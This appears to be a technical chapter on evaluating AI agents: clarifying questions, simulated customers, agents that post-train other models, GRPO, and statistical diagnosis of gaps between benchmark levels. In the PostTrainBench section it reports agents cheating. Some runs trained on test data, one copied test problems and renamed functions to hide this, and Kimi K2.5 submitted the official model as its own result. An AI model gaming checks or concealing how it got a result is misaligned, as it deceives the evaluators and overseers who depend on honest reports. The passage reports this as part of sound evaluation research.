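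The drop doesn't seem to reflect a permanent limit. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the last piece of a split instruction, then answer as they would have if given the whole instruction at once. Llama-3.1-8B's score on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training answers came from the model's own single-turn behaviour, so it could evidently already solve many of the problems it had been failing.

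In all these experiments, the user supplies every piece of information whether or not the model asks. The experiments therefore test whether a model can wait, keep track and correct itself, but not whether it can find out what is missing.

### Knowing when to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test that directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took programming tasks and database questions that models could already solve, and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. For example, a database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. The agent has a tool for asking a human, played by a language model, who reveals a fact only if the agent's question targets it.

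The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

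These drops are larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the designers kept only tasks that models almost always fail without asking. The simulated human also answers vague questions with "irrelevant question", where a colleague might ask what the agent meant. Still, the same models succeed once they have the facts, so the comparison shows that their main difficulty is getting those facts.

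Small omissions add up in interactive tasks, just as errors do. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts. If a task lacks four facts and the omissions are independent, Opus would obtain all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, close to its actual 39.3%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4, which obtained 23% of the facts, gives less than 1%, while its actual figure was 17.3%, probably because its questions cluster in certain tasks.

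An agent could obtain every fact by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measure precision, the share of its questions that target a real gap. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, gets a combined score (the F1 defined earlier) of 14.5%. Asking everything at the start wouldn't work either, because many gaps appear only during the work. When Opus 4.6 could read the task and ask questions but not access the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%.

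Every gap in HiL-Bench matters, which isn't true of most real requests. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes gaps that don't matter in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of planning problems in which a person holds some of the facts. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Some problems come in pairs whose missing facts have the same form, but only one of those facts changes the best plan. A good agent asks only about that one. When planning a meeting, for example, it would ask whether Melissa is taking a train on Monday morning, but not which platform the train leaves from.

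### A simulated customer

In Sierra's τ-bench, the agent has to get its information from a customer played by a language model. The agent sees the customer's messages but not the instructions the model receives. For example, the model may be told to play Mia Li, who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and will cancel and rebook if a change is impossible. The agent looks up her reservation, learns that she has a basic economy ticket, and finds in the airline's policy that such tickets can't be changed but can be cancelled within 24 hours of booking. It then has to explain this and get her consent. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal, and a program then checks the database.

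This works only if the hidden instructions allow exactly one correct outcome. If they didn't say how Mia wanted to pay, she might choose a different card in each run, and the final database would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. The designers ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for such ambiguities.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts all succeed, comes from this benchmark. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

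$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, and $k=4$. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, which is too high on average, because the lucky samples raise the result more than the unlucky ones lower it.

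GPT-5.4's results on ThinkingBox-Bench showed that an agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 50%, while one that solves each task half the time has a pass^4 of about 6%.

Pass^k depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. In the original experiments, the designers set the agent's model to be as predictable as possible and let the customer's wording vary. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average and fewer than 25% of them eight times in a row. The second figure shows how well it coped with different wordings of the same request. That figure would probably have been higher if the customer had always used the same words.

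### Do simulated customers behave like people?

Sierra checked samples of 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator, and attributed at most 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. Because Sierra checked only failed conversations, it could detect simulated customers who confused the agent but not those who made the task too easy.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and kept GPT-4o as the agent. It used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, set by how many times the agent had solved the task in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

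The averages differed little, but the errors at particular difficulty levels were larger, averaging 15.1 points across levels. The simulator made the hardest tasks look too hard, since the agent solved none of them with simulated customers but 30.8% with American participants. It made moderately difficult tasks look too easy, since the agent solved 60% of them with simulated customers but 39.0% with American participants.

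The first of these errors may be partly due to chance. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent could probably solve some of the "impossible" tasks occasionally. Chance doesn't explain the overestimate for the moderately difficult tasks, which is better evidence of a fault in the simulator, though each level has only three tasks.

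The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English, where the simulator's average error was 11.7 points, and in 39.4% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, where the average error was 20.3 points. The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

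In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and showed less uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

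People also differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate sets of human conversations for the same tasks and, using much the same measure as Seshadri and colleagues, found an average error of 8.1 points between sets. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 9.6 points, hardly more than the difference between two groups of people. With the newer GPT-5.1, it was 17.2 points, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer.

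Human participants aren't a perfect standard either, because they were playing a role from written instructions and could fail to follow them. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators to the customer alone. For example, if a participant forgets to ask for the second of two refunds, the agent fails because the final database is wrong, even though a real customer who asked for one refund and got it would have no complaint.

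### Less cooperative users

Some researchers make simulated users difficult to work with. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), the users ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but eventually supply everything the agent needs. Agents did significantly worse with these users on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older collection of service dialogues.

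How much this matters depends on how common such users are. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 classified 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots and found awkward user behaviour in 22.6% of them. The most common kind was leaving out necessary details. If an agent succeeded with 60% of cooperative users and 40% of awkward ones, its success rate on this mixture would be about 55%. A benchmark with only cooperative users would overstate that rate by about five points, and one with only awkward users would understate it by about 15.

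Awkward users are more useful for finding faults than for estimating a success rate. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the state of a conversation partway through, replace one customer message with another meant to have the same intent, and continue from there. Six ordinary conversations per task exposed at least one failure in 40 of the airline tasks, while two ordinary conversations and four such branches exposed failures in 43 and used slightly fewer tokens.

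The simulator may cause some of those failures. A model judge rated about 25% of the replacement messages as missing the intent of the task, compared with 28% of the simulator's original messages. Nakash and colleagues take this as evidence that their replacements are no worse than the originals, but it also suggests that an ordinary simulated customer often departs from its instructions. An agent that does exactly what such a customer asks may then fail the database check.

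### Agent, simulator or number of steps?

A lower score on an interactive task could come from the agent, the simulator or the larger number of things that have to go right. Some benchmarks let researchers separate these causes better than others.

In HiL-Bench, supplying the missing facts removes the drop, so most of it comes from the agent. The requirement to obtain every fact also contributes a little, and the strict simulated human may too.

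InteractiveWorld's simulated person doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap between static and interactive scores. The simulated person completed every task with perfect advice and none without advice. When three people took over the role on 36 of the tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded on 42.6% of them, compared with 36.1% with the simulator, while the other three assistants' scores changed by less than three points. The number of required states explains a good part of the gap, and the rest probably reflects the assistants' difficulty in keeping track and speaking at the right time.

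The simulated person has an easier role in InteractiveWorld than in τ-bench, which may be why it matches people better. It only has to follow advice, whereas a τ-bench customer holds information that the agent needs. If the customer volunteers everything in the first message, the agent no longer has to ask for it, which makes the task less interactive. A high score on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent can draw information out of people. A low score is ambiguous too, because the customer may have departed from its instructions. Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by running the same agent with several simulators and a small group of people, or by removing the user altogether, as τ²-bench allows.

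## A benchmark with all three levels: Agent² RL-Bench

Agent² RL-Bench tests whether an agent can post-train another model. Chen and colleagues released it in April 2026 and revised their paper in May. Its six tasks fall into the same three levels as the meeting errand: training against a fixed rule, training for a judge, and reinforcement learning in a live environment.

Each run involves a driver model, which runs the agent, and a base model, which the agent trains. The levels describe what the base model has to learn, so at level 1 it works on static tasks that a program can check. The agent's own work is interactive at every level. It runs commands, sees the results and can lose hours to a mistake, so errors can accumulate even at level 1.

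### One run

One of the six tasks is ALFWorld, a collection of text games set in a house. In one game, the base model might have to put a clean mug on a shelf. It reads a description of the room, gives a command such as "open cabinet 2", and reads the result. *AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models on the same games, lists 3,553 for training and 134 for validation in unfamiliar settings.

The agent starts in an isolated workspace that contains the base model, the task data, instructions and a grading interface. A run then goes roughly like this:

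1. The agent reads the instructions, looks at the data and writes a training program.
2. It runs the program, fixes whatever crashes, and ends up with a new version of the model.
3. It submits that version through the grading interface and gets a score.
4. It uses the score to decide what to change, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

The budget is fixed, so every failed attempt leaves less for the next one. The benchmark's software records each submission and code change, then produces a report after the run. Researchers can use it to check how the agent got its result, for example whether the best model came from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

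Repeated grading can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose it submits five equally good models whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, so an agent that keeps the top-scoring model will seem to have made progress.

### What the agent has to build

At level 1, the agent needs a working training program and suitable data. A fixed rule makes the data easy to check. The agent can collect solved examples, or run the base model on many problems and keep the answers that the rule accepts. Supervised fine-tuning on this data may be enough.

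Level 2 tasks have no stored answer that defines success, so the agent has to work out which responses the judge scores highly and produce examples of them. If it uses the judge's scores as a reward, it also has to check whether the model it is training is learning to exploit the judge.

Level 3 requires what Chen and colleagues call closed-loop online reinforcement learning. "Online" means the rollouts come from the current version of the model, so the agent needs software that alternates between collecting scored rollouts and updating the model.

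A similar task in *Singularity-Bench* illustrates how much engineering this takes. The agent gets a minimal framework, 12 hours and four graphics processors (GPUs), and has to turn a model into a coding agent. It must decide how to split the GPUs between producing rollouts and updating the model. Rollouts with many commands are slow, so this split largely determines how many updates fit into the 12 hours.

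Smaller details can also ruin the training. A rollout contains both the model's commands and the environment's replies, and training should update the model only on the commands. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains models to search for information, follows the standard practice of masking the environment's text. Without the mask, training would also change how likely the model is to write search results itself.

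### How GRPO works

The best ALFWorld run used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes several independent attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), another study that trains models on ALFWorld, uses groups of eight attempts, the sample standard deviation and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

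Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.463. The advantage of each success is

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.463}=1.62$$

and the advantage of each failure is

$$\frac{0-0.25}{0.463}=-0.54$$

If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 2.5, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

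When the reward depends only on the outcome, every command in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model opens three empty cabinets before it finds the mug and then succeeds, training also makes opening those cabinets more likely. Training takes many groups of attempts to distinguish the useful commands from the useless ones.

### Why a warm-up helps

ALFWorld's base model succeeds in about 5% of its games. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is

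$$0.95^8\approx0.66$$

The model therefore learns nothing from about 66% of the groups, although the agent still has to spend time producing them. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all games are equally hard. If the model always won the easiest 5% of games and never won the others, no group would contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would provide no training signal.

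In a warm-up before GRPO, the agent fine-tunes the model on examples of successful games to raise its success rate. If the rate rises to 30%, only about 6% of the groups contain no success. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* collects 16 groups at a time, so the number of useful groups in each batch would rise from about 5 to about 15.

The examples can come from a stronger model. One of that study's warm-ups trains the model on all of a teacher model's attempts, and another uses only the successful ones. The full schedule has 40 warm-up steps followed by 60 steps of GRPO.

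A low success rate slows reinforcement learning but doesn't always stop it. In *AgentWorld*, four reinforcement learning methods raised a model's success rate on software repair from 5% to between 13% and 16%, and GRPO did best. GRPO also becomes less efficient near the end of successful training. At a success rate of 93%, all eight attempts succeed in about 56% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal either.

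### Results

Chen and colleagues tested agents built from five agent systems and six driver models. In the best ALFWorld run, the agent fine-tuned the base model on examples and then trained it with GRPO on live rollouts. The model's score rose from 4.85% to 93.28%, which would be 125 of the 134 validation games. Both stages contributed, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole 88-point gain.

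On DeepSearchQA, a set of questions that require extended searching, the gain was only 2.75 points, which is within the noise of the evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning produced the best final model on most tasks, and online reinforcement learning did so only on ALFWorld. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning can immediately use thousands of ready-made examples, while reinforcement learning has to generate its rollouts one command at a time, including the failed ones.

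Some of these figures changed between the April and May versions. The starting score on ALFWorld went from 5.97% (8 of 134 games) to 4.85%, which hardly affects the gain. The May figure doesn't match a whole number of games out of 134, so it may be an average over two measurements (13 successes in 268 games would give 4.85%). Chen and colleagues also changed their description of the agent from "RL-only" to "RL-oriented", which fits better with the supervised warm-up.

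The change in how Chen and colleagues describe the drivers matters more. In April, they reported that replacing the driver within one scaffold changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. The May summary instead describes "large single-run differences" between agents. The newer wording is more careful, because one run per agent isn't enough to tell a better driver from a luckier run.

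Luck can greatly affect scores in this kind of work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, ran its leading agents three times on each task. When GPT-5.2 trained models to call software functions, those models scored 52.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points across runs, so two runs of the same agent could easily differ by more than 40 points.

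### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench pairs four base models with seven target benchmarks, which makes 28 tasks. For each one, the agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the base model's score on the target. It gets internet access but no training data or starter code.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before training, the model solved none of the first 20 problems the agent tested it on. The agent found a dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A final round with up to 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

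In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with an overall score of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the official versions, post-trained by the models' own developers, scored 51.1%. The overall score is a weighted average, and results differ widely between the targets. The last column below gives the share of the gap between the untrained and official models that Opus 4.6 closed.

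| Target | Scorer | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | Official | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | rule | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | rule | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | rule | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | judge | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | rule | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
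| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | rule | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | judge | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

Part of the gain comes from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, so the untrained models' 8.5% mostly reflects answers the program couldn't read, and 25.5% is no better than guessing. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models, the overall score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. Most of Opus 4.6's improvement was therefore possible without training.

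Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. They always used GRPO after a supervised stage, with a simple check for correct answers as the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO on 33% of tasks and scored 16.4% overall, while Opus 4.6 used it on 3%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that GRPO was a bad choice.

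Some agents cheated. A model judge inspected the code and data from each run and flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test material. In one, the agent copied test problems and changed the function names to hide it. After its own training failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, but undetected cheating could still inflate the results.

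### Progress since March

The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, and newer agents have scored higher. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) improved the scaffold by giving agents written workflows for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent has to try a small training run before a full one and record what it learned from each round. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%.

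Yu and colleagues also removed the workflows one at a time on the tasks with Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.4 scored 32.6% with all of them and 26.7% with none. It scored 20.2% when only the training workflow was removed, and about 24% when only the evaluation or only the logging workflow was removed. All three scores are lower than the score with no workflows, so the workflows seem to depend on one another, although differences between runs may explain part of this.

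Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, improved the driver instead. They built 281 post-training tasks from research papers and an evaluation platform, and had frontier models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent avoided common mistakes and produced a better model. One such mistake is leaving the setting for ending a reply unchanged, so that the trained model doesn't stop when its reply is complete. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%. The number of tasks in which it completed at least one training run rose from 15 to all 28.

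| Agent's driver | Set-up | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | original benchmark | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | AutoTrainess | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | official version 1.1 | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | official version 1.1 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | official version 1.1 | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gao and colleagues | 36.4% |

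The share of the gap to the official models that the best agents close has thus risen from 36% to 66%. The set-ups differ in their GPUs, scaffolds and available data, so small differences in the table mean little. But GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in the tests by Gao and colleagues and 27.2% in the official ones, which suggests the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

Part of DeepSeek's lead comes from distillation, in which the agent has a larger model write training examples for the smaller one. DeepSeek did this in 10 runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gao and colleagues note that the rules allow distillation, but that it may raise scores through a relatively simple strategy.

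### Are the three levels nested?

In April, Chen and colleagues claimed only that each level adds "a structural requirement that prior levels do not impose". A level can add a new requirement and drop an earlier one, so the levels aren't necessarily nested.

ALFWorld uses a fixed rule to determine whether the mug is on the shelf, so the agent doesn't have to deal with a judge as it does at level 2. An agent that can build a reliable training loop but never notices when a model is exploiting a judge could therefore fail at level 2 and succeed on ALFWorld. In the earlier notation, $R_2$ is not a subset of $R_3$, at least for this task. Level 2 and ALFWorld each add a different requirement to level 1, and an agent would need to meet both only if a judge also scored the rollouts in a live environment.

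ALFWorld also seems to require the skills of level 1. The best run there began with supervised fine-tuning, so the agent needed those skills before it could use GRPO well.

All of PostTrainBench's targets are static, so it has no level 3, but the first two levels can be roughly compared. The judge-scored targets are not consistently harder to improve on. Opus 4.6 closed more of the gap on health advice than on programming or competition maths, and only slightly less on creative writing than on competition maths. The subject seems to affect difficulty at least as much as the scoring method does.

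Agents can also avoid the requirement that a level is meant to add. Six of the ten DeepSeek runs that used distillation were on the two judge-scored targets. Imitating a stronger model can improve a model's health advice without using the judge's scores as a reward. An agent could also fine-tune a model on recorded ALFWorld games without building an online reinforcement learning loop. Whether that would count as passing depends on the pass mark, but Agent² RL-Bench sets none and reports gains in points. Online reinforcement learning is an added requirement only if no supervised method can reach the pass mark.

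*Singularity-Bench* requires the improvement in its coding-agent task to come from reinforcement learning and prohibits supervised fine-tuning and distillation. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on this task and the benchmark's other five. In April, Chen and colleagues had found only one task on which online reinforcement learning gave the best result, so the strongest agents have clearly improved, though the two benchmarks use different tasks and budgets. The ban on supervised fine-tuning also rules out a supervised warm-up, so a method like GRPO can work on this task only if the base model already succeeds on some of its attempts.

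## Using the gaps between levels to diagnose an agent

An evaluator can take five steps to find out whether an agent fails a level because of the requirement which that level added:

1. Score each level separately, because an overall average hides where the failures are.
2. Subtract each level's score from the score of the level below it.
3. Check that only one requirement changed between the two levels.
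4. Repeat the runs to see whether the gap is larger than the agent's ordinary variation.
5. Read the transcripts of failed attempts to confirm that the new requirement caused the failures.

Step 3 is the hardest to satisfy, because many benchmarks put different tasks on different levels.

### Why a gap has several possible causes

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of meeting tasks when both calendars are in the prompt, and at 50% when it has to write to the other person. Even an agent that can ask useful questions could show this 30-point gap, for any of several reasons. The second set of tasks may have harder content, such as people in several time zones, or take twenty steps instead of two. A judge may score the second set and reject some good work. Or the scaffold may show the agent only the last few messages, so that it can't see what the other person said earlier.

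Paired variants rule out most of these explanations. Both versions have the same meeting, people, scaffold and scoring rule, but only one gives the agent Melissa's constraints at the start. Length is harder to hold fixed, because asking for them takes extra steps.

### Where models differ most

A gap can also be a difference between two models on the same level. The hardest level doesn't always separate them best. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on writing graphs (sets of points joined by lines) that meet stated conditions. The models answer in a single response, so they are not acting as agents. The six levels run from L0 to L5. L1 sets one explicit condition, L2 sets at least four, and L5 requires a series of edits to an existing graph.

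The gap between the strongest three models and the weakest three was 0.219 on L2, the third level, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.106 on L5 and 0.073 on L3. One L2 task had seven conditions, and the answer was a three-by-five grid of points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all seven conditions, while GPT-4o-mini wrote 19 points and broke four conditions.

Requiring several conditions at once magnifies small differences between models, much as adding steps does. If one model meets each condition 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, the first meets all seven about 70% of the time and the second about 21%.

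The scoring may also contribute to the peak at L2. From L3 upwards, the score includes a measure of similarity to reference graphs, and all 12 models scored 0.58 or 0.59 on this measure at L4. A component that varies so little makes the models' overall scores more alike. Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that each level is harder than the one before, because a good L5 answer need not meet the kind of condition that L1 sets.

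### Removing the user or supplying the plan

τ²-bench shows how to separate two requirements by removing each in turn. In its 114 telecom tasks, a simulated customer has a phone problem, such as no mobile data. The agent controls the carrier's records and can switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off the phone's airplane mode. In 2025, Sierra ran these tasks in three settings:

| Setting | Must the agent work out the repair? | Must it guide the customer? |
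|---|---|---|
| Default | yes | yes |
| No-User | yes | no |
| Oracle Plan | no | yes |

In the No-User setting, the agent gets a ticket describing the problem and operates the phone itself. With the Oracle Plan, it gets the full list of actions but still has to talk the customer through some of them.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default setting, and o4-mini solved 42%. Removing the user raised GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25, which implies scores of about 52% and 67%. Supplying the plan also helped both models, and it helped o4-mini more.

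The results only partly support Sierra's conclusion that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks, more so than reasoning. GPT-4.1 still failed about 48% of the tasks when it had nobody to talk to, so reasoning over a long procedure seems to have caused more of its failures than dealing with the customer did.

Comparing the three settings task by task is more informative than comparing their averages. If the agent solves a task only when it controls the phone, the problem is likely communication. If it solves the task only when given the plan, the problem is likely reasoning. If either change is enough, the agent can probably meet each requirement alone but not both at once. If neither helps, the agent may lack both abilities, or the task may be too long.

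In the No-User setting, however, the ticket also states what counts as success, and the agent no longer depends on the simulated customer's behaviour. Sierra's annotators found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations, so these errors could account for about 6 of the 18 points. According to *Global Coherence* (2026), only 71 of the 114 tasks list solution actions for both the agent and the customer, so those 71 are the best for diagnosing coordination.

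A gap can also shrink because scores have reached the floor. On short tasks, the models scored 30 to 40 points higher without the user, but on longer tasks the advantage fell below 20 points. Sierra takes this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck. But the default score was close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions, so the gap there was roughly equal to the No-User score. The smaller gap doesn't show that communication becomes easier on long tasks.

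With stronger agents, there are now few telecom failures to explain. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed only four conversations in one set of telecom tasks.

### Checking the cause in the transcripts

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) combines a removal experiment with a reading of the failures. In its puzzles, three agents running on the same model work together to defuse a bomb. One sees the bomb but cannot hear, one has the manual but can only send hand emoji, and one can cut the wires but cannot see. A team of GPT-5.6 Luna agents solved 41% of the puzzles, while a single Luna agent with all the information and tools solved 90% of the same ones.

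The gap depended on what the puzzle required. These are results for the simpler versions of four kinds of puzzle:

| What the puzzle requires | Team | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on a fact | 74.1% | 96.3% |
| Cutting at the right moment | 27.8% | 100% |
| Ignoring a misleading sign | 33.3% | 100% |
| Remembering earlier flashes of a light | 44.4% | 44.4% |

In the memory puzzles, agents see only the last three rounds, so they have to keep repeating their count of the flashes. Every failure of the single agent came from a missing count, so coordination can't be the only obstacle in these puzzles. The team scored the same but may have failed for a different reason, and we would have to read the transcripts to find out.

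Li and colleagues classified all 771 team failures across seven models. Three language models independently assigned each failure one of eight causes, a model then settled disagreements, and a person reviewed the disputed cases. About 60% of the failures were in communication, for example because the team never agreed on what a gesture meant. About 25% were in reasoning and 14% in execution, mostly because an agent hesitated after receiving a correct instruction.

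Classifying failures by cause distinguishes models that need different fixes. Communication problems caused about 75% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures but only 30% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Most of Gemini's failures were reasoning errors, but it failed only 30 times, so its percentages are rough. Nobody checked the cases where the three models that classified the failures agreed on a cause, so any error they shared would have gone uncorrected.

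### Counting paired results

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in both a static and an interactive form, a design that InteractiveWorld uses:

| | Solved in interactive form | Failed in interactive form |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in static form** | 50 | 20 |
| **Failed in static form** | 5 | 25 |

The agent scores 70% on the static tasks and 55% on the interactive ones. McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be chance. It uses only the 25 tasks with different results in the two forms. If the forms were equally hard for the agent, those tasks should split roughly evenly. With $b=20$ static-only successes and $c=5$ interactive-only successes, the statistic is

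$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{15^2}{25}=9$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.3% of the time ($p\approx0.003$). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 24 points. If the agent had got the same scores on 100 static tasks and 100 unrelated interactive ones, $p$ would be about 0.03 and the interval about 2 to 28 points. The two sets of tasks might also differ in content.

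When a level has only two tasks, each run once, $p$ is 0.5 even if the agent solves both in static form and fails both in interactive form, because two coin tosses match half the time. At least six tasks must change, all in the same direction, before $p$ falls below 0.05. Agent² RL-Bench averages two tasks per level, so its single-run differences can't support a diagnosis by level.

The test gives no information about individual tasks. An agent that solves every task half the time in either form would on average have 25 static-only and 25 interactive-only successes out of 100 tasks. So the agent may have failed the interactive form of some of the 20 tasks in the table by bad luck, and the evaluator has to repeat them before looking for a cause.

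### How many runs?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this luck by running twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Making the models' choice of words as predictable as possible did not remove the variation.

In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens while working on Django, a web framework. One run then wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. An evaluator who read only the failed transcript might conclude that the model can't find the right place to edit.

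The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. For a typical set-up, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference takes this many runs per agent:

| Difference between two agents | Runs of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

A single level usually has fewer tasks than the full benchmark, so its score varies more. With 50 similar tasks, the variation would be about three times as large, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 15 runs instead of two.

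Sometimes many results from one run all depend on the same chance event. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 26% of comparisons between single scores from two identical systems showed "significant" differences.

### How the scaffold changes the gap

Running both levels with one scaffold makes the comparison fair, but another scaffold might produce a different gap between them. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on the first two levels of GAIA. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before acting. The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, excluding attempts interrupted by a fault in a provider's software.

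| Model | Level 1 (points) | Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap between Opus's level 1 and level 2 scores almost disappeared when the scaffold changed, so a weakness in the model at longer tasks can't fully explain it. With ReAct, Opus scored about 83% on level 1 and 56% on level 2. With the planner, actor and rater, it scored 84% on level 2, and its level 1 score was within three points of ReAct's. Part of the change may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

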